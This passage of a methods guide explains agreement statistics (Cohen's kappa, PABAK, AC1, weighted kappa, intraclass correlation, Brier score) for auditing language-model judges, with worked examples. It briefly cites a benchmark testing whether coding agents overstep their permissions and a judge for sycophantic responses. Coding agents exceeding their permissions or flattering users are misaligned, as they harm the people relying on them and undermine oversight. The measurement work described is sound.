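Some researchers choose kappa because their labels are unbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations…* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of how chatbots respond to users with psychosis. Four models each answered 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions, which gave 64 responses. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The two people's kappa over the 448 judgments was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

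Gemini's kappa with this consensus was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Kappas for individual questions ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Reese and colleagues preferred kappa to the F1 score because they considered it robust to class imbalance, and they expected the judges to answer "no" too often. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive labels that are correct. For the labeller in the table above, F1 falls from 0.90 at a base rate of 50% to 0.64 at 10% and 0.15 at 1%. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 and 0.14, so it is no more robust than F1 when positives are rare. Kappa does have an advantage when positives are common. If 90% of items are positive, a judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95 but a kappa of 0. Kappa is robust in that a judge can't raise it by always choosing the common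 label, but its value still depends heavily on how common that label is.

This makes the results by question harder to interpret. The jury's lowest kappa, 0.34, was for whether a response embellishes a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that this question is too abstract, which is plausible, but kappa could also be low because "yes" answers are rare. Gemini's kappa of 1.00 on missing referrals doesn't have this problem, because kappa equals 1 only when agreement is perfect, whatever the base rate.

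Combining questions can also inflate kappa. Suppose two questions have the same number of responses, and the right answer is "yes" for 90% of responses to the first and 10% of responses to the second. A judge that ignores the responses and always answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has a kappa of 0 on each question, but a kappa of 0.80 when the answers are pooled.

In real data the effect can be much smaller. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find software bugs, compared judges' decisions with the majority vote of three people on six groups of 100 items. The groups' base rates ranged from 23% to 78%. The pooled kappa was 0.85, and the six groups' kappas, computed from the published counts, average 0.82. If an audit set covers several questions, it is safer to track each one separately, as Reese and colleagues did alongside their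 overall figure.

### When failures are very rare

MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, runs judges that look for failures that occur far less than 1% of the time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or the mishandling of a student in crisis. The judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases. A review, partly by fixed rules and partly by people, confirmed 24 of the flags, or 0.6%.

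The 21 judges gave 52,122 verdicts on these cases. Nobody knows how many failures they missed, but if they missed none, raw agreement with a correct reference was 92.4%, PABAK was 0.85 and kappa was 0.01. Any missed failures would make all three lower. Someone who looked only at raw agreement or PABAK would have seen nothing wrong with a system in which more than 99% of the flags were false.

The team then changed the judges so that each one flags a response only if all of its repeated runs, up to five, fail it. They also picked a model for each judge individually and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures count. The flags fell to 88, and people confirmed 43 of them (49%). If we again assume that the judges missed no failures, raw agreement rises to 99.9% and kappa to 0.66. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the team tuned the judges on the same test cases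 and changed the review procedure between the two measurements.

Requiring every run to fail reduces false alarms, but it can also let real failures through. A random audit set would not reveal this. If one response in 10,000 fails, a sample of several hundred will usually contain no failures, and kappa will be zero or undefined. MagicSchool instead wrote 570 severe failures, had people confirm each one, and measured the share that the judges caught. Before the changes, this share ranged from 73% to 100% across judges. Afterward, every judge caught all of its cases. Some judges had only 12 cases, and Rohlfs and colleagues chose failures meant to be unmistakable, so the result does not show how many ordinary failures the judges catch.

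The company also had a case of drift when a vendor upgraded the model behind its factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in one day. The responses had not become worse, but the team needed a lot of time to establish that. Re-running the judge on a frozen audit set would have shown directly that the judge had changed.

### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who distrust kappa on unbalanced labels usually turn to one of two alternatives. *PABAK*, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement to 50% for two labels, whatever their real frequencies:

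$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{1-0.5} = 2P_o - 1$$

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) depends only on observed agreement. PABAK is raw agreement on another scale, so it can't detect anything that raw agreement misses.

Gwet's *AC1* keeps kappa's general form but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, with $\pi$ as the average of $b$ and $q$, the formula in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reduces to

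$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

AC1's chance-agreement term is at most 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as one label comes to dominate, whereas Cohen's grows towards 1. For the labeller in the table, AC1 therefore rises as positives become rarer, from 0.80 at a base rate of 50% to 0.87 at 10% and 0.89 at 1%. AC1 still depends on the base rate, but it changes much less than kappa does.

There are reasonable arguments for using AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which helps when samples are small and labels unbalanced. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) chose AC1 on the grounds that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one label is common. The argument is that two careful annotators who both label 95% of items negative have mostly recognised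 real negatives, so it seems wrong to attribute as much of their agreement to chance as kappa does.

The trouble is what AC1 does with a useless labeller. Here are two labellers on items with a base rate of 5%:

| Labeller | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of 90% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Always negative | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

PABAK and AC1 are both higher for the labeller that finds none of the positives than for the one that finds nine in ten. If a provider's update made a labeller stop using the rare label, both measures would rise.

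Something close to this occurs in real data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three models judged whether medical answers recommended tests or specialists. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000, while Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375. These figures are consistent with Llama almost never assigning the label, and with Qwen assigning it to about half of the answers that Olmo labelled positive. AC1 would be about 0.96 for both pairs.

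*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a second example, this time with people. Pairs of experts judged whether individual comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct. On comments by human reviewers, they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. On comments by AI reviewers, they agreed 87.6% of the time, and AC1 was almost the same at 0.84, but kappa was 0.47. If the two experts in a pair called about equally many comments incorrect, then when one called a human reviewer's comment incorrect, the other did too only about a fifth of the time. For AI reviewers' comments, the other did so just over half the time.

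A low kappa is often deserved. If the labels are meant to find rare items, agreement on the common ones is easy to achieve, and *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) is right to call its kappa of 0.29 more honest than its raw agreement of 95.1%, when chance alone would give 93.0%. But the labeller in the first table is equally good in every row, and its kappa still ranges from 0.80 to 0.14. A low kappa therefore shows that the labels are a poor guide to the rare class in that set, but not that the labeller has become worse or would do badly where positives are common.

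*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, reports that a Gemini judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation and of −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types. The paper attributes the negative values to the rarity of the violations. But in the formula, the base rate affects only the size of kappa. Its sign is that of $Se+Sp-1$, so a negative kappa means that the judge flagged a smaller share of real violations than of acceptable behaviour. With so few violations this may well be chance, but high raw agreement does not justify dismissing the negative kappas.

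Switching from kappa to AC1 partway through a project is a mistake. *Multi-Label Agreement* reports Vach and Gerke's view that AC1 is based on a different model from kappa and doesn't fix its problems. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the two values are not comparable, so a threshold set for kappa doesn't apply to AC1.

### Error rates and a fixed base rate

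Reporting sensitivity and specificity avoids much of this argument. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating language-model judges by Youden's J, $Se+Sp-1$, which also appears in the formula for kappa. J weights both classes equally and doesn't change with the base rate as long as the two error rates stay the same. For the labeller in the first table, J is 0.80 in every row.

J has the opposite weakness because it doesn't reflect how many false alarms a small error rate produces. MagicSchool's original judges wrongly flagged 7.6% of the acceptable cases. If they caught every failure, their J was 0.92, even though 99.4% of their flags were false. For a team that reads every flag, the share of correct flags matters more than J, and that share, unlike J, depends on the base rate.

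A single kappa value can also hide which kinds of errors the labeller makes. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a judge of sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user) reached a kappa of 0.78 with the human consensus on 73 responses. It raised no false alarms but missed three of the nine sycophantic responses. Whether those misses are acceptable depends on the judge's purpose, which kappa doesn't take into account.

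The simplest remedy is to record the four counts of the two-by-two table at every check. Every measure in this section can be computed from them. When each check uses a fresh sample, the counts also make it possible to correct kappa for changes in the base rate. The user computes sensitivity and specificity from each sample, then calculates kappa from them using the same base rate every time, such as the baseline's. In the example where the base rate fell from 30% to 20%, this gives a kappa of 0.77 for both quarters.

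The same calculation shows how a published kappa might change at a different base rate. The counts in *CheckerBench* give a pooled sensitivity of 93.7% and specificity of 91.4%. Kappa is 0.85 in its sample, where 55% of items are positive. If only 5% were positive, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.49.

Reweighting needs enough positives to measure sensitivity, and it assumes that error rates are the same from one set of items to another. They may not be, since the error rates of Li's judges varied widely with the coding agent whose repairs they were grading. Reweighting to a fixed base rate cannot correct for that variation.

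## Weighted kappa and intraclass correlation for ordered and numeric labels

Cohen's kappa depends only on whether two labels match, which is enough for "hateful" and "not hateful". But many labellers give scores, and scoring a text 4 when the consensus is 5 is a smaller error than scoring it 1. Suppose two labellers score the 100 earnings-call transcripts for clarity from 1 to 5, and the human consensus puts 20 transcripts at each level:

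| Consensus score | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten 1s, ten 2s | ten 1s, ten 5s |
| 2 | ten 1s, ten 2s | twenty 2s |
| 3 | twenty 3s | twenty 3s |
| 4 | twenty 4s | twenty 4s |
| 5 | twenty 5s | ten 1s, ten 5s |

Each labeller matches the consensus on 80 transcripts and uses every score 20 times. Chance agreement is therefore 20%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75 for both. But A confuses only the two lowest scores, while B gives the lowest score to half of the clearest transcripts and the highest score to half of the vaguest.

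### Giving near misses a smaller weight

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his statistic to allow for disagreements of different sizes. Each pair of scores $i$ and $j$ gets a disagreement weight $w_{ij}$, which is zero when the scores match. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the labeller scores $i$ and the consensus scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, weighted kappa is

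$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

As in plain kappa, $E_{ij}$ is the labeller's frequency of score $i$ times the consensus's frequency of score $j$. The weights are usually either *linear*, $w_{ij}=|i-j|$, or *quadratic*, $w_{ij}=(i-j)^2$. A four-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement with linear weights and sixteen times as much with quadratic ones. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the formula gives plain kappa.

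With each score used equally often, the average disagreement expected by chance is 1.6 with linear weights and 4.0 with quadratic weights. Labeller A misses 20% of the items by one point, so its average disagreement is 0.2 with either set of weights. Labeller B misses 20% by four points, so its average disagreement is 0.8 with linear weights and 3.2 with quadratic weights.

| | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
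|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Labeller B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The user has to choose the weights, and *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* warns that the choice can change the conclusion. Quadratic weights usually give higher values than linear ones because most misses are small. This makes quadratic kappa less sensitive to some kinds of drift. Suppose a labeller agrees perfectly with the consensus on the 100 transcripts, and then an update changes ten of its labels from 3 to 4. Plain kappa falls from 1 to 0.88 and linear kappa to 0.94, but quadratic kappa only falls to 0.98.

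Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, showed that quadratic kappa can stay the same when exact agreement rises. In one example, two raters score 30 items on a five-point scale and agree exactly on 40% of them. Adding ten items that both raters score 3 increases exact agreement to 55%. Plain kappa rises from 0.26 to 0.40 and linear kappa from 0.55 to 0.59, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.775. Warrens proved that adding items that both raters give the middle score leaves quadratic kappa unchanged whenever the scale has an odd number of points and one rater's scores are distributed symmetrically around the middle. He recommends linear weights for anyone who wants to report a single number.

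An audit set with 20 items at each of five levels meets his condition by design. The paradox matters little when the set is frozen, because nobody adds items and a label that changes from 3 to 4 still lowers quadratic kappa. It matters more when someone compares two audit sets, because one could contain many more agreed middle scores without changing its quadratic kappa.

Like plain kappa, weighted kappa is undefined when both sides give every item the same score. *TripleGrader* (2026), an annotation platform that computes quadratic kappa on grades from 0 to 10, reports the value as not available in that case.

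### Splitting the variance of numeric scores

For scores from 0 to 100, most cells of an agreement table would be empty. The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead starts from a model of where differences between scores come from. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

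Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $\beta_j$ is how lenient or strict rater $j$ is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. An audit has two raters, the labeller and the human consensus. The last three terms have variances $\sigma_I^2$ (item), $\sigma_R^2$ (rater) and $\sigma_E^2$ (error). An ICC is the item variance as a share of the total variance, and its forms differ in which variances the total includes.

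Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, set out six forms and guidelines for choosing among them. Each form has two numbers in its name. The first stands for the design of the study, and the second shows whether the result applies to a single rating or to the average of $k$ ratings:

| Form | Design | Single rating | Average of $k$ ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | Each item has its own random set of raters | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_W^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_W^2/k}$ |
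| ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | The same raters score every item; differences in leniency count | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2)/k}$ |
| ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | The same raters score every item; differences in leniency do not count | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_E^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_E^2/k}$ |

In the first row, $\sigma_W^2$ combines rater differences and error, because that design cannot separate them. The second row measures *absolute agreement*, i.e. whether the raters give the same scores. The third measures *consistency*, i.e. whether their scores rise and fall together by the same amounts.

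James describes the second of these forms as treating the raters as a random sample from a larger population, and the third as treating them as the only raters of interest. An audit seems to fit the third form's assumption about raters, since nobody drew the labeller at random. McGraw and Wong, who expanded the framework in 1996, separated the choice between random and fixed raters from the choice between absolute agreement and consistency. In their notation, an audit of a labeller that scores each item once needs ICC(A,1), the single-rating form for absolute agreement.

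Software estimates this from *mean squares*, the output of an analysis of variance. $MS_I$ reflects the spread of the items' average scores, $MS_R$ the spread of the raters' averages, and $MS_E$ the remaining error. For $n$ items and the two raters of an audit, the formula that Li, Zhao and colleagues use reduces to

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_I-MS_E}{MS_I+MS_E+2\,(MS_R-MS_E)/n}$$

### Absolute agreement and consistency after a shift

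Suppose the item variance is 1.0, the error variance is 0.25, and the labeller is on average exactly as strict as the consensus. Both absolute agreement and consistency are then 1.0/(1.0 + 0.25) = 0.80. An update now makes the labeller score everything half a point higher. The two raters' averages differ by 0.5, so their variance is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1.0}{1.0+0.25} = 0.80 \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{1.0}{1.0+0.125+0.25} = 0.73$$

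With 100 items, the mean squares for this case are $MS_I$ = 2.25, $MS_R$ = 12.75 and $MS_E$ = 0.25, and the formula above also gives 0.73.

The shift doesn't change the consistency ICC or the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The correlation also stays the same if a labeller compresses the scale. If a labeller's scores rose in a straight line with the consensus but had only half its spread, the correlation would be 1.00 and the consistency ICC 0.80.

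Some researchers prefer consistency for language models. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses absolute agreement between human graders but consistency between each model and the human consensus. The argument is that a model that marks every student 0.3 points too low is easy to correct, whereas a model that ranks students wrongly is hard to fix. This makes sense for a one-off validation, but in tracking, a correction fitted at the baseline becomes wrong when the offset changes, and measuring consistency does not reveal that change.

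Published baselines often use the consistency form anyway. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding* (2026) reports ICC(3,1) values of 0.67 and 0.71 for two ratings of therapy transcripts by OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone who later re-ran the model and compared only these figures could miss a uniform shift in its scores. Such shifts are realistic, since the average score changed with every model update in Sunkavalli's study of essay graders.

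A small offset lowers absolute agreement only slightly, because the formula squares the offset. In the example, a shift of 0.2 points would lower it from 0.80 to 0.79. If a project reports the average clarity of a company's earnings calls each year, the same shift would change that average by the full 0.2 points.

A shift can also raise absolute agreement. If the labeller was half a point too strict at the baseline, scoring everything half a point higher raises agreement from 0.73 to 0.80. The scores are now closer to the human ones, but a time series that combines scores from before and after the update has a jump in it. The signed average difference between labeller and consensus is therefore worth recording at every check.

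### The range of the items

An ICC measures errors relative to the differences between items, so it also depends on which items are in the set. With the same errors but an item variance of 0.5 instead of 1.0, consistency in the example falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67.

The results of Li, Zhao and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average. These are three of the benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5:

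| Benchmark | What the raters score | Average difference, as a share of the scale | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 10.2% | 0.905 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 10.0% | 0.582 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended questions | 8.5% | 0.517 |

MT-Bench has the smallest average difference of the six benchmarks but also the lowest ICC. This is probably because sentence pairs range from unrelated to identical, while most summaries and language-model answers are of fairly similar quality, so errors of the same size obscure more of the real differences between them. The individual ICCs are rough estimates, since each benchmark has only 25 items. Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the average difference together with the ICC. A team that saw only the ICCs might accept a judge of sentence similarity and reject a judge of summaries, even if both gave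 scores equally close to the human ones.

A low ICC for a subset of items needs the same caution. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) had three language models score 6,858 quotations from 210 articles on Bayesian models of the mind. The score runs from 0 to 100, divided into seven bands, and measures how far the quoted author treats a Bayesian model as a description of real mental or neural mechanisms and not just as a useful tool. The ICC among the three language models was 0.83 for quotations in the two most common bands, but only 0.14 for those in the three middle bands. Kucuk and colleagues attribute the low figure to hedged and ambiguous passages.

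Part of the drop comes from the narrower range of the middle bands, which all lie between 28 and 72, while the two common bands are far apart, at 11–27 and 73–89. If the quotations are spread evenly over the bands in each group and sit at the band midpoints, the item variance is about 960 for the common bands and 130 for the middle ones. If the errors were also the same size in both groups, an ICC of 0.83 for the common bands would mean an ICC of about 0.40 for the middle ones. By this rough calculation, the narrower range explains more than half of the drop, and the ambiguity of the passages could explain the rest.

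For the same reason, the ICC depends partly on how the audit set is designed. Scores spread evenly over five levels have a variance of 2.0. If the proportions are instead 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, as they might be in an ordinary corpus, the variance is 1.2. With an error variance of 0.25, consistency is 0.89 in the first set and 0.83 in the second. Freezing the set keeps the real differences between items constant between checks, but a fresh sample with a narrower spread could make an unchanged labeller look worse.

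### Quadratic kappa as an intraclass correlation

In 1973 Fleiss and Cohen showed that quadratic weighted kappa can be interpreted as an ICC. Let $m_L$ and $m_C$ be the average scores of the labeller and the consensus, $s_L^2$ and $s_C^2$ their variances, and $s_{LC}$ their covariance. The average squared difference between the two sets of scores is

$$s_L^2+s_C^2-2s_{LC}+(m_L-m_C)^2$$

By chance, the scores would be unrelated and the covariance would be zero. Putting both quantities into the formula for weighted kappa gives

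$$\kappa_q = \frac{2s_{LC}}{s_L^2+s_C^2+(m_L-m_C)^2}$$

In the example with the half-point shift, the covariance is 1.0 and each variance is 1.25, so $\kappa_q$ = 2.0/(1.25 + 1.25 + 0.25) = 0.73, the same as the absolute-agreement ICC. Without the last term in the denominator, the formula gives the consistency ICC, 0.80.

The equivalence between weighted kappa and the ICC requires two raters, quadratic weights, and equally spaced numeric categories, such as 1 to 5. The ICC must also be the single-rating form for absolute agreement. Even then, the two values differ slightly in small samples, but the gap shrinks as the number of items grows. Linearly weighted kappa does not have this relationship with the ICC.

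When the conditions hold, reporting both quadratic kappa and ICC(A,1) adds no information, and a match between them is not independent confirmation. Like the ICC, quadratic kappa is sensitive to the range of the items.

With only two labels, every mismatch has the same size, so plain and weighted kappa are identical. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) shows that an ICC on labels coded 0 and 1 approaches Cohen's kappa as the number of items grows, so the ICC also depends on the base rate. Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, report an ICC of 0.92 for whether human coders found any symptom in an excerpt of a medical conversation, and a kappa of 0.91 for which symptoms they found. These figures are comparable only if the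 ICC is the single-rating form for absolute agreement, and even then the two sets of labels have different base rates.

### More points, fewer points and merged categories

Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, examined how weighted kappa changes with the number of categories, and Warrens cites their finding that quadratic kappa tends to rise as categories are added. To see why, take three labellers that each score 60% of items exactly right and miss the other 40% by one point. Their scales have three, five and ten points, and both the labeller and the consensus use every point equally often:

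| Points on the scale | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Some of the increase is justified, since one point is half the range of a three-point scale but only a ninth of the range of a ten-point scale. Still, all three labellers would fail a minimum of 0.80 on plain kappa, two on linear kappa and only one on quadratic kappa, so a minimum is meaningful only for a particular coefficient and scale.

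Merging categories can move kappa in either direction, even though the labeller's original scores stay the same. Merging scores 1 and 2 removes all of labeller A's errors and raises kappa from 0.75 to 1.00. Merging 4 and 5 instead lowers kappa to 0.72, because the errors remain while chance agreement increases from 20% to 28%.

Merging categories can also hide the worst disagreements. Kucuk and colleagues combined their seven bands into three tiers, called extremes, middle and dominant, and all three models chose the same tier for 75.2% of the quotations. But the dominant tier contains both the 11–27 and 73–89 bands, so two models that gave a quotation 19 and 81 would count as agreeing even though they disagreed about the author's basic position.

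Li, Zhao and colleagues found that raters don't simply rescale their judgments when a scale's numeric range changes, even when no categories are merged. If they did, moving from 0–10 to 0–100 would leave the ICC and weighted kappa unchanged, because multiplying all scores by ten affects neither. The researchers let raters use fractions on every scale, so that only the range differed. The ICC between the students' and the models' averages was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

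The researchers conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement overall, but the evidence for a general rule is weak because 0–10 was best for MT-Bench and 0–100 for STS-B. Changing only the temperature moved Llama's ICC on the 0–10 scale between 0.694 and 0.753, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst scales. The stronger result comes from comparing each model's own scores across the three scales. After the researchers converted the scores to a common range, the ICC averaged 0.95 for ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, but 0.74 for MT-Bench. A project that changes the scale in its prompt therefore needs a new baseline, even if it converts the old scores.

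A labeller can also make a scale coarser without being told to. With one of Kucuk and colleagues' earlier prompts, the models put 99% of their scores exactly at the midpoint of a band. Their reliability score, which combines the ICC with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 on held-out quotations, compared with 0.76 for the final prompt, which made the models use the whole scale. The researchers had also removed hints about the expected answers, so the midpoints explain at most part of the difference. They were right to reject the earlier prompt, because its scores contained little more information than the band labels. Counting how often the labeller uses each value would reveal such a change when the ICC does not.

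Different coefficients can give different values for the same labels. For the 6,858 quotations, the ICC was 0.80, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was 0.58. The first two treat near misses as partial agreement, while Fleiss' kappa counts only labels in the same band as agreement. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* computed 20 coefficients on each of four data sets and also found very different values for the same data. A fall from 0.80 to 0.58 between two reports might therefore reflect only a change of coefficient.

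### Averages over runs and over items

Averaging reduces random error, so the ICC of an average of several ratings is higher than that of a single rating. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models score 122 summaries that medical students wrote about virtual patients. The rubric has six components, two scored 0 or 1 and four scored from 0 to 2. Each model scored every summary five times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero.

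Across all models and prompts, the ICC between the five runs was at least 0.88, while Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The ICC is ICC(1,5), the reliability of the average of five runs. The corresponding value for one run is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}_k}{k-(k-1)\,\text{ICC}_k}$$

With an ICC of 0.88 for five runs, this gives 0.88/(5 − 4 × 0.88) = 0.59. The same conversion for each model, with the prompt that contained neither examples nor a request for step-by-step reasoning, gives:

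| Model | ICC, average of five runs | ICC, one run | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Much of the contradiction disappears once both coefficients describe single runs. Credit for near misses on the 0–2 components may explain some of the remaining gap. An offset between the models' scales and the human experts' scale, which Stadler and colleagues suggest as the cause, cannot explain it. Both coefficients compare a model's runs only with each other, so an offset that is the same in every run affects neither.

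For the same reason, neither coefficient measures agreement with people. Claude's five runs were identical with this prompt, but only 59% of its scores matched the experts'. A project that labels each item once should use the single-run ICC, because the 0.88 applies to scores averaged across runs.

Averaging over *items* has a similar effect, because random errors on single items can largely cancel out in a document's average. In the study by Kucuk and colleagues, the models' ICC was 0.80 for single quotations, while their article-level scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. These figures differ in both unit and coefficient, so the higher one does not mean that the scores for single quotations were better than the ICC suggests.

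Averaging does not remove a shift that affects every item. Suppose each document contains 25 items, and half of the item variance of 1.0 lies between documents and half within them. With an error variance of 0.25 per item, the document averages have a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/25 = 0.52 and an error variance of only 0.01. The labeller again starts scoring everything half a point higher:

| | Consistency, before and after | Absolute agreement, before | Absolute agreement, after |
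|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Document averages | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Absolute agreement on document averages drops by 0.19 instead of 0.07, because averaging leaves little random error to mask the shift. A correlation between document averages, like the one for Kucuk and colleagues' articles, would stay as high as before.

The audit should measure agreement at the same level the project uses the labels. If the results depend on document averages, the audit set needs whole documents, or at least enough items from each to form an average. With one item from each of a hundred documents, the audit can only measure agreement on single items.

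The table below shows which coefficient suits each type of label, largely in line with James's survey. It also lists what to record at each check so that you can interpret a change in the coefficient.

| Labels | Coefficient | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | Cohen's kappa | The four counts of the two-by-two table |
| Several categories without an order | Cohen's kappa | The full table of labeller against consensus |
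| Ordered categories, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, with the same weights at every check | The full table and the average difference |
| Numeric scores, such as 0 to 100 | ICC(A,1) | The average difference and the spread of both sets of scores |
| Averages over runs or items | ICC(A,1) computed on the averages the project uses | The number of runs or items in each average |
| More than two sets of categorical labels | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if labels are ordered or missing | Agreement for each pair |
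| Probabilities | Brier score | The stated probabilities and the outcomes |

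## The Brier score for labels given as probabilities

Kappa and the ICC do not account for how confident the labeller is. Some projects use that confidence, for example to send uncertain items to a person or to average probabilities over a corpus instead of counting labels. An audit for such a project has to check the probabilities themselves, usually with the Brier score.

### The formula and why it is proper

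Let $p_i$ be the labeller's probability that item $i$ is positive, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the consensus label is positive and 0 if it is negative. The Brier score for $n$ items is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A labeller that is certain and right every time scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, defined it for any number of classes. If $f_{ij}$ is the probability given to class $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, the score is

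$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

This version runs from 0 to 2. With two labels it is twice the modern score, because an error on one label comes with an equal error on the other. A third version scores only the label the model chose. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, compares the model's stated probability of being right with whether it was right. A random guess with 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average in this third version, but 0.75 by Brier's formula. The baseline record should therefore state which version was used.

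Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Suppose that a share $q$ of items like this one is positive and the labeller gives the probability $p$. Its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the score is lowest when $p=q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *strictly proper* if only the true belief gives the best expected result. The absolute error $|p-y|$ is not proper, as Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. With $q$ = 0.8, answering 80% gives an expected absolute error of 0.32 and answering 100% gives 0.20, so exaggerating improves the score. The expected squared errors for the same answers are 0.16 and 0.20, so answering 80% is better under the Brier score.

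The people who configure a language model might try to make it score well in the audit. If they chose the prompt with the lowest absolute error, they would tend to end up with an overconfident labeller.

### Confidence can drift while the labels stay the same

In the 100-item example from the first section, the labeller was right on 80 items. Suppose that it gives 80% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. An update then raises its confidence to 99% without changing a single label:

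$$0.8\times0.01^2+0.2\times0.99^2\approx0.196$$

Kappa stays at 0.60 and the flip rate is zero. But if people review every label with less than 90% confidence, they would check all 100 items before the update and none after it, so 20 errors would then get through.

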